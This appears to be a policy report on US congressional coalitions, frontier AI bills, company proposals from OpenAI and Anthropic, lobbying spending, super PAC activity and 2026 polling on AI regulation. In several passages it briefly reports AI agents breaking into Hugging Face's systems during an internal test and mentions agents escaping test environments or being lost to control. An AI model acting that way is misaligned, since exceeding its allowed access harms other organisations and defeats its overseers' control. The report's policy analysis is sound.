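Members of Congress often support the same bill for different reasons, and those reasons help predict when they will stop agreeing. The groups below are rough, and some members belong to more than one.

| Group | Main concern | Examples | Easiest to win over with | Likely to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch Republicans | Losing to China, burdens on business | Ted Cruz, Ted Budd | Narrow rules on catastrophic risk that also displace state laws | Licensing, a federal floor |
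| Republicans who distrust large technology companies | Corporate power, harm to families and artists | Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn | Investigations, lawsuits, child protection | Blocking state laws with nothing in return |
| Security-minded members of both parties | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | Mark Warner, Josh Gottheimer, Mike Lawler, Nathaniel Moran | Government testing, shutdown controls | Rules that apply only after an incident |
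| Democrats focused on workers, children and consumers | Lost jobs, unfair decisions, unsafe products | Maria Cantwell | A broad bill with independent audits | A narrow bill that weakens state protections |
| Opponents of superintelligence | Loss of human control, concentrated power | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar, Ro Khanna | A halt to the most advanced development | Relying on companies' own safety plans |

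Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, gave the light-touch position its fullest form in September 2025. His framework had five aims: faster innovation, free speech, an end to conflicting state rules, action against AI-enabled fraud, and the defense of human dignity. None of them dealt with dangerous capabilities in frontier models. With it he announced the SANDBOX Act, which would loosen existing rules:

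1. A company that develops or uses AI identifies a federal regulation that stands in its way.
2. It asks the government to waive or modify the rule.
3. The government may agree for two years at a time, under a written agreement that makes the company responsible for reducing risks to health and consumers.
4. Congress receives regular reports on how often agencies have waived or modified rules, so that it can see which ones may need changing, according to Nextgov's *Cruz unveils new AI framework as blueprint for future legislation* (2025).

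Cruz said a sandbox is "not a free pass" because companies would still have to obey ordinary law. But a developer would have been able to avoid some duties without taking on any new ones for frontier safety.

Hawley favors mandatory rules because he distrusts technology companies. Besides his testing bill, he opened an investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, also have a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Blackburn's position is less clear. She broke with Cruz over the moratorium because she wanted to protect children and musicians, but the testing bill she joined in February was Cantwell's voluntary one. Conservatives may also resist federal preemption. Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

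Security draws the broadest coalition. Democrats Adam Schiff and George Whitesides and Republicans Jim Banks and Bob Latta back the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Whitesides's office lists Google, the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on extinction risk, among the bill's endorsers. Members focused on security still disagree about whether safeguards should be mandatory or voluntary. Gottheimer called this a central disagreement in AI policy, MeriTalk reported in November.

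Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, create an independent safety agency and require companies to report breaches. Few of his new colleagues will go that far. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants Congress to act quickly but said that "this talk about human extinction is over the top" (Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*). He was more worried that swarms of AI agents might take over a bank, a water system or a hospital.

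### The Warner and Cantwell frameworks

Warner and Cantwell both published broad plans in 2026, and both may lead important committees in January. In his Framework for America's AI Future, released in July, Warner proposed a SAFE AI Act that would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models and would prohibit software meant to bypass their safety controls. A separate bill would let verified AI agents use major online platforms on a consumer's behalf, and a new fund would pay for retraining and other help for workers. The plan therefore appeals to two of the groups in the table. But in September Warner told Reuters that only a set of safety protocols could pass in the short term, and suggested Britain's as a possible template.

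Cantwell released her framework on October 7. As described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, it would work roughly like this for a developer:

1. NIST writes standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and agents that escape a test environment.
2. Government and independent experts test models continuously, and the developer gives them the access they need.
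3. Independent auditors check that the developer meets the federal safeguards before it releases a covered model.
4. The developer discloses serious risks and reports incidents, such as losing control of an agent or the failure of a critical safeguard.

She added human oversight of decisions about jobs, health care and credit, and a "red phone" to China for AI emergencies.

It is unclear how much power Cantwell's plan would give the government over a model's release. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, observed that her introduction makes an independent audit a condition of releasing a covered model, but her section on audits does not repeat the condition. It also noted that NIST's standards are usually voluntary, and it approved of that part of her plan. But a voluntary standard becomes compulsory in practice if a company cannot release a model without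 passing an audit against it. The ambiguity could help Cantwell appeal both to colleagues concerned about security and to those who favor light regulation, but a bill would have to specify whether release depends on an audit.

She also did not specify whether federal rules would override state ones. Cato considered this a serious flaw because states could keep adding requirements. But the omission leaves her free to bargain with Republicans, who want a national standard more than almost anything else in an AI bill.

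### Where the groups can vote together

In September 2026, Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over a "duty of care", a legal obligation for AI developers to take reasonable precautions against harm. Under the proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a developer was meeting this duty and send government auditors to test its products. The senators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model's release, and a clause to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks (Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)).

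According to a Senate aide and lobbyists, Cruz had become willing to discuss compulsory testing and perhaps a power to stop a model's release. A year earlier he had been offering companies waivers, so if their account is right, this would be the largest change by any leading Republican. But being willing to discuss these measures does not mean he had agreed to them. Thune said on the record that Congress could put guardrails around the more serious threats without harming America's position in the AI race. Warner thought the bill relied too heavily on reports made after an incident, which suggests either that he had read a weaker version or that the testing powers were still unsettled.

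The talks also show that hopeful statements can be a poor guide to what will happen. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Nineteen days later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether a bill would appear before the election. In November, Cruz said he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). He may well mean it, but he was also about to lose his chairmanship, and a senator going into the minority has good reason to call for cooperation.

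Democrats will need at least four Republican senators for cloture. Thune, Cruz, Hawley and Young have each supported some federal role in testing or overseeing advanced models. But Young has backed voluntary standards and Hawley compulsory testing, while Thune and Cruz were negotiating a bill that would override some state laws. Because of these differences, a single bill could easily fail to win all four.

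House members can probably agree most easily on disclosure and outside audits. Sam Liccardo said large developers and safety advocates already supported both, Saxena reported. On November 19, Whitesides, Moran and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which gives members who want such rules a place to organize. They plan to endorse and develop bipartisan bills, brief colleagues quickly after an AI incident, connect congressional offices with outside experts, and give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute (Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026)).

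Counting its three chairs, the caucus began with 21 Democrats and eight Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, thought the number of Republicans notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Three of the eight represent Utah, where the White House had tried to stop a Republican's frontier safety bill in February. Still, the 29 members make up less than 7% of the House, and joining a caucus commits them to very little. Casar and Khanna, who would ban superintelligence, belong to it along with Obernolte, who wants a federal ceiling on state rules. They could all vote to make companies report incidents, but they would split over halting development, and Lieu, another member, would not support Obernolte's ceiling.

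Advocacy groups have formed a similarly mixed alliance. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and others in asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor, meaning minimum rules that states could exceed. The standards and audits could attract security-minded Republicans, but the floor would put off Cruz.

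### The case against mandatory rules, and the replies

Republicans who object to regulation most often cite competition with China. Cruz told the September 2025 hearing that the race was existential for America's economy and values, and that a Chinese victory would risk a world order "built on surveillance and coercion". An American law would not bind Chinese developers. And if each generation of models helps to build the next, a delay of a few months could shrink the United States' lead by more than a few months.

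Thune answered that narrow rules need not slow the leaders down. Warner went further and argued for working with China and other AI powers, because dangerous agents and the people who misuse them can cross borders. He thought American companies would benefit from an independent international inspector. Cooperation with Beijing may fail, but Thune's answer does not depend on it. Competition with China is a strong argument against a long halt but a fairly weak one against a duty to report a stolen model or an escaped agent, since reporting takes little time and may help keep the technology out of foreign hands.

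Cruz also argued that existing law covers AI. Judges are applying consumer protection, contract, negligence and copyright law to it, and in his words, "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI". General laws have an advantage because they punish harm that has happened, so nobody has to predict which technology will cause it.

Warner replied that Congress "can't wait to have an incident" and then look for a fix. A lawsuit can compensate the victims of a small failure, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. Existing law may not cover the smaller failures either. The bills from Hawley and Murphy in the Senate and Lori Trahan in the House would create new grounds for suing over hacking by AI agents, which would be unnecessary if victims already had a clear claim.

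Others think Congress would be acting too soon or with too little knowledge. Speaker Johnson said in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology, and wanted a partnership with industry (Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*). Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, accepted that voters want guardrails but said they would take a lot of time to work through. They have a point, since the 2024 roadmap acknowledged that tests might not be able to measure a model's capabilities, and a statute written around the chatbots of 2023 could easily have failed to cover the agents of 2026.

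If Congress lacks expertise, it can leave the technical details to experts and let them update the standards, as Cantwell proposes. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, a witness at her July hearing, said the government employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts who may know things a software company does not. The ten House members who wrote in September also saw a risk in waiting, and warned that Congress "may not receive another warning shot".

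Cost is a more complicated objection, because opponents of regulation disagree about who would pay. Trump said strong rules would bankrupt the industry's leaders. Cato feared that detailed disclosure rules would instead hurt smaller businesses and entrench the incumbents, who can afford the lawyers. Cato's argument is more plausible for paperwork, which costs about the same whatever a company's size. Supporters reply that the main frontier bills demand less of small developers. That answers most of the objection, but it is less help to a mid-sized company just above the cutoff, which has to compete with much richer rivals.

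Cato worried most about political power. It warned that mandatory government audits could become an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs, and that officials who vet models before release could abuse that power or restrict speech. Court review, which the Senate negotiators were discussing, would be one safeguard. Cantwell's independent auditors could be another if officials had to rely on their findings. Supporters of a statute can also cite the suspension of Claude Fable 5 as a sign that companies are exposed to such power even without a new law.

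## Company proposals, lobbying and campaign money

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both asked Congress to impose mandatory safety requirements on companies like themselves, but they disagreed about whether the government should be able to stop a model. Anthropic and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also gave tens of millions of dollars to opposing groups in the midterm elections.

### OpenAI's return to mandatory rules

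Sam Altman's 2023 support for licensing did not last. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed regulatory relief in exchange for working with the government, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Two months later Altman told senators he wanted rules that would not slow the industry down.

The company moved partway back on June 2, 2026, when it published a blueprint for a federal law. Under OpenAI's blueprint, large developers would publish safety frameworks, secure their model weights, report serious incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. These duties largely follow the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI added compulsory testing by CAISI:

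1. Congress makes CAISI permanent, funds it, and lets it hire quickly at competitive pay.
2. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, developers must submit their most capable models to it before public release.
3. CAISI tests each model and its safeguards, and recommends changes.
4. The developer decides whether to release the model, and publishes the findings and its response to them.
5. If CAISI misses a deadline set by law, the developer may release the model without penalty.

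This involves testing (5 on the scale of obligations) but does not require permission (6). Altman was in Washington that week to argue against requiring government approval for new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

In her critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan pointed out that the testing requirement would be weak if CAISI were understaffed, because a developer could wait for the overworked center to miss its deadline. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill has the same weakness, though its reviewers' recommendations would generally be binding. Khan also questioned OpenAI's plan for a new market of private assessors. She thought the government might do the work faster and more independently itself, since there are only about five frontier labs to assess.

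The Hugging Face breach in July exposed a gap in the blueprint. OpenAI had proposed reports on incidents involving deployed models, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. In August the company asked California to add rules to SB 53, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), later described the request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. If a model broke through another organization's security during development or evaluation and got into its protected systems, the developer would have to notify that organization promptly in writing, a duty that would have applied to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach.

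Lehane's September 9 post was OpenAI's firmest call for federal rules since 2023. He wrote that the country needed "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and that Congress should act before it adjourned. He argued that the rules should cover only the few well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems and should not be used to restrict open models. He said OpenAI expected to support legislation that would materially raise safety standards, but he did not endorse a federal bill by name.

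He was more specific about state legislation, endorsing four California bills on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and Lehane said the company changed its position because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

### Anthropic's June framework and September essay

Anthropic backed SB 53 in September 2025 but said it would prefer a federal law, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. On June 10, 2026, it published its own plan for a federal law, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

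That compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. The money test is also broader, since a company needs to meet only one of its two conditions. A research company that had spent $20 billion on AI over three years and earned almost nothing would be exempt from most of the FRONTIER Act's duties, but Anthropic's framework would cover it in full.

Covered companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the company's best models would then publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. Anthropic worried that companies would seek out lenient evaluators, and suggested that the government rate them and perhaps assign the best ones at random in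 high-stakes cases.

Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block or deter dangerous releases, which OpenAI had ruled out eight days earlier. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the company's ideas as far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington. Under the broadest of the framework's several options, an agency could act if a company skipped a required report, used a biased or unqualified evaluator, gave the evaluator too little time or access, or deployed a model that an assessment had found to pose a significant catastrophic risk. The agency could fine the company, bar it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court first.

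On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing to place outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinate the pace of development across the industry, and cooperate with other countries. A July letter from AI company employees had a similar title, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei also warned in September that unchecked development could let automated systems seize "the entire internet" within six to 12 months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

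Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for a law, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI (2026). ETV Bharat (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. The companies could drop any of these promises. Coordinating the pace of development would also be legally risky because antitrust law limits agreements between competitors.

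### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating privately in Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, describes the draft as putting the June framework's ideas into legislation, and uses the framework's revenue and spending thresholds as a guide to which developers would be covered. The bill would require those developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.

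Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly. The developer could pay its evaluator directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. An evaluator that found an imminent danger listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department. The FRONTIER Act sets the same deadline, but the two proposals differ sharply on what happens after the report.

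| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., if the Commerce Department asks |
| Size of the danger | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Source of the danger | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious crimes by the model itself, or loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |
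| Proof | A preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" at a hearing if the developer asks for one | A detailed finding that no alternative would prevent the harm, which the judge reviews without deferring to the department |
| The model in the meantime | Suspended at once, for up to 45 days | Available until the judge rules |
| Outside assessors | Licensed by the government | Registered with the government |

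Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model could soon help someone shut down a regional power grid. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could take the model offline that day and argue with the developer afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would first have to persuade a judge, with a written case that explains why a lesser measure, such as blocking certain users, would not be enough. The delay could be short, since federal judges can act within hours in an emergency. But Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who read the draft, said it would also have the judge consider the harm to the developer, with no comparable provision for the harm of leaving the model online.

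Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions from Calvin and other critics in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was more favorable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered. He preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to the FRONTIER Act's, but thought it weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write detailed rules. He also objected that the government would not license auditors, since unlicensed firms could compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit, much the same danger Anthropic had identified in June.

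The draft would override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. One critic estimated that this would replace almost all of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Calvin also read the draft as stopping states from suspending a model to protect their own residents.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft was in line with the June framework, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. This is partly right, since the draft requires a judge and the framework had offered court enforcement as one option. But one of the framework's options would also have let the government seek to block further releases by a company that skipped a required evaluation or gave its evaluator too little time or access, while the draft would allow blocking only for an imminent catastrophe. In June Anthropic had also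 opposed any preemption unless the federal law matched the strongest measures in its framework, and the draft does not meet that condition. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, made the same objection.

### What the lobbying records show

Companies must disclose to Congress what they spend on federal lobbying. In 2023, companies specializing in AI spent relatively little. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were spending amounts closer to those of much older companies.

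| Company | Earlier spending | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least $50,000 (July to September 2023) | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $380,000 (all of 2023) | $1.53 million |
| Nvidia | $640,000 (all of 2024) | $2.15 million |

The early figures for Anthropic come from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) and those for OpenAI from PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). The rest come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Infobae's headline total, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, is higher than the $5.79 million in the table because the companies use different accounting methods. Nvidia reports under a tax-code definition of lobbying, so its figure is not strictly comparable with those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

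Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter on lobbying, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Both companies lobby on many other issues, so their totals are a poor measure of lobbying on frontier AI. The same is true of Nvidia, which lobbied on chip exports, 6G networks and quantum computing as well as AI design.

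The filings list subjects but not positions, so a company that lists a bill may be supporting it, opposing it or trying to change one clause, as Exame pointed out. Anthropic's filings included export controls, children's online safety and a bill on who pays for data centers' electricity. OpenAI's included cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information, which would matter if the labs ever tried to slow AI development together.

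### Super PACs and their donors

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025, wants light federal rules that replace state ones. The newsletter hrnews1 (2026) reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that the network said it raised $125 million that year, but its main committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission showed only $50.3 million. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The network supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that Build American AI had announced a $10 million advertising campaign for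 a single federal rulebook.

Public First, the main group on the other side, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded it. Its political group, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's $40 million is about seven times what it reported spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, based on the half-year figure in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) plus the third-quarter figure.

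Meta set up two super PACs. Lau and colleagues reported that one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, pledged "tens of millions" of dollars to state-level candidates. The pledge is better evidence of Meta's opposition to state AI laws than of what Meta wants from Congress.

Groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent heavily on the midterms. Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Critics of the industry sometimes say otherwise. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Infobae that the money was all on the side of no regulation. Technology donors' wider giving leaned heavily toward Republicans. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the election, and Andreessen and Horowitz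 gave $116 million in all. But such donors also care about taxes, cryptocurrency and other issues.

### Races in which AI money mattered

When NDTV Profit published its count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed had won, with two races undecided, compared with 10 of the 17 Public First backed. But Leading the Future chose many candidates in safe seats, so its 85% success rate mostly reflects its choice of likely winners. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an Intercept analysis that hrnews1 described.

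| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, House, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8 million against Alex Bores. Public First: $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| Colorado, House | Public First supported Manny Rutinel | Rutinel won |
| California, House | Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
| North Carolina, House, Democratic primary | Public First: over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
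| Montana, House | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for Aaron Flint. Guardrails Alliance, a newer pro-regulation group: over $1 million against him | Flint lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a linked committee: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |

The races of Bores, Rutinel and Wiener are the best test of whether voters would punish a politician for regulating AI, since each candidate was known for a state AI law. Rutinel and Wiener won. Bores lost even though his allies spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, so the industry's money can't fully explain his defeat.

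In the other races, AI policy is harder to separate from other factors. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, during a strong year for Democrats. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran on technology, but her agenda included online protections for children and phone-free schools, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). The groups' advertisements often avoided the subject of AI. Leading the Future's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, did not mention it directly, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

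The winners of the fight over Bores lost support because of it. OpenAI employees objected strongly to the role of their president, Brockman, who backed out of giving a second $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again.

Candidates did not always share their backers' views. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that Leading the Future supported Jay Obernolte in his June primary as a "proven" legislative champion. He went on to sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would at least replace state frontier laws, as the group wants. The group also spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, but he came out in favor of state AI regulation.

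### Why companies support regulation

Concern about catastrophe is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic supported regulation. OpenAI endorsed bills it had previously declined to support, and Anthropic asked for a power to block model releases, including its own. But both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and investors like to know what the rules will be. After the incidents of 2026, the companies might also have expected regulation regardless and preferred to help write it.

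The documents offer better evidence that the companies want to displace state laws. Both companies' plans would replace state rules on frontier safety with federal ones. OpenAI's support for state laws is consistent with this, because its strategy of "reverse federalism" is to have states agree on common rules that Congress then adopts and makes exclusive. OpenAI may also be giving up little by supporting state laws in the meantime. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror the industry's existing practice had become law. Khan warned that Congress could preempt those laws years before the federal testing meant to replace them was ready.

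The proposals could plausibly give the large companies an advantage over smaller rivals, but this is a weaker motive for making them. The proposals exempt start-ups, and the heaviest costs would fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and a few equally rich competitors. But the burden would be greatest for a company just reaching the frontier. Khan compared the audits and tests to a "tollbooth" at that point, and noted that OpenAI had not said where the tollbooth would be or who would pay.

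Judging by the companies' published positions, protection from liability is the least convincing explanation. OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors", though its wording leaves room for narrower protection. Anthropic wrote that complying with a federal law should not give a company immunity or even a presumption in its favor. Calvin was concerned that Anthropic's draft would limit courts' power to stop a model, which is different from shielding the company from claims for damages.

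The Trump administration's past conduct may explain Anthropic's position better than any of these. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company, and the Commerce Department had forced its best models offline for 18 days. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that White House officials at first insisted that Anthropic guarantee nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. After that, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved and every other agency barred from acting. Bullock acknowledged that someone who takes safety seriously might still weaken the emergency powers if they did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. But the law would also apply under later presidents and to less careful companies. A short provisional order, reviewed by a judge within days, would protect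 Anthropic from the treatment it received in June without leaving a dangerous model online during litigation.

### What spending records cannot show

Disclosure rules leave out some of the most useful information. Public filings do not identify who paid for Build American AI's campaign, and lobbying reports do not show what a lobbyist asked for or whether a lawmaker agreed.

It is also unclear whether the money changed any votes in Congress, because neither chamber has held a floor vote on safety duties for frontier developers. Even after such a vote, a link between donations and votes would be hard to interpret, because Leading the Future looks for candidates who already agree with it and might vote its way without its money. Researchers would learn more from members who changed position after receiving support, or after seeing a colleague attacked.

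Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, argued that Leading the Future had tried to frighten lawmakers out of working on AI safety at all, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. If it worked, this would leave little evidence, because the result would be bills that nobody introduced. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thought members now feared voters more than the industry's money.

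## Opinion polls, survey experiments and the 2026 election

Most Americans in both parties want rules for powerful AI systems, but few of them voted mainly on AI in November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and some of them took the result as a mandate to regulate the industry. Voters showed a strong dislike of the data centers where companies train and run AI models, but there is much less evidence that a candidate's position on frontier models changed anyone's vote.

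### General worry about AI

The most useful long series measures feelings about AI rather than views on policy. Pew Research Center (2026) asks adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Among 3,488 people surveyed from June 22 to 28, 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and had already reached 52% by the summer of 2023, so nearly all of the increase came early. The public was about as worried when Congress held its first hearings as when members were proposing shutdown powers, so general worry explains little of the change in federal attitudes between those points.

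Republicans and Democrats have also converged in their concern about AI. Republicans had been more worried since 2021, but by June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to the Pew analysis in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026).

In a second series, which Gallup runs with Bentley University, attitudes toward AI instead improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults (Gallup, 2026). The questions cover AI's overall impact, how businesses use it and its effect on jobs. Neither series measures support for frontier rules, since someone who fears losing a job to AI may have no opinion on whether the government should test a model before release.

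### Support for rules and testing

Polls that ask about regulation usually find larger majorities. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, found majorities in favor of government regulation and testing by independent experts. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for regulation, gives that survey's results by party in *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026). Polls in 2026 asked a wider range of questions. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* covers the government's record, and *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) reports how urgent voters thought the subject was. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked about specific powers over the most powerful systems.

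| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Should the government maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes (88% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans, 79% of independents) |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | 65% "too little" (77% of Democrats, 53% of Republicans, 72% of independents) |
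| Fox News, May 15–18, 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very |
| Verasight, July 2026 | 1,690 adults | Should the federal government have authority to block a risky system? | 80% support |

Verasight's questions are the closest to the bills in Congress. It found 89% support for making companies disclose safety test results, and the same for independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Even a power to block a system, which is a much stricter measure, had 80% support. People may want all three, but they also tend to agree with proposals that sound protective, and short poll questions rarely explain how long a review would take or what it would cost.

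The gap between the parties depends on the question. It is nine points in the Gallup survey and 24 in Annenberg's, perhaps because Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record while Trump was in office. Some Republicans may have been defending their president. Gallup's question combines AI safety with data security, so a person who cares only about privacy could say yes.

Many people also doubt the officials who would enforce the rules. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats had become more skeptical of the government than Republicans were, a reversal of the earlier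 pattern. In the Verasight poll, 43% thought regulations drafted by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

### Trade-offs and survey experiments

Support for a rule is more convincing when the question mentions a drawback. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes an April 2026 survey in which a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead in AI to China. Republicans were more opposed than other voters, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it.

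The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) included counterarguments in its questions. In June the institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of options. They preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When standards were not an option, they preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%. According to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026), 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted safeguards to be required. These voters' views seem closer to the FRONTIER Act than to the Sanders and Casar ban. But the institute campaigns for AI safety rules and wrote the questions. A middle option also tends to attract people who have not thought much about a subject.

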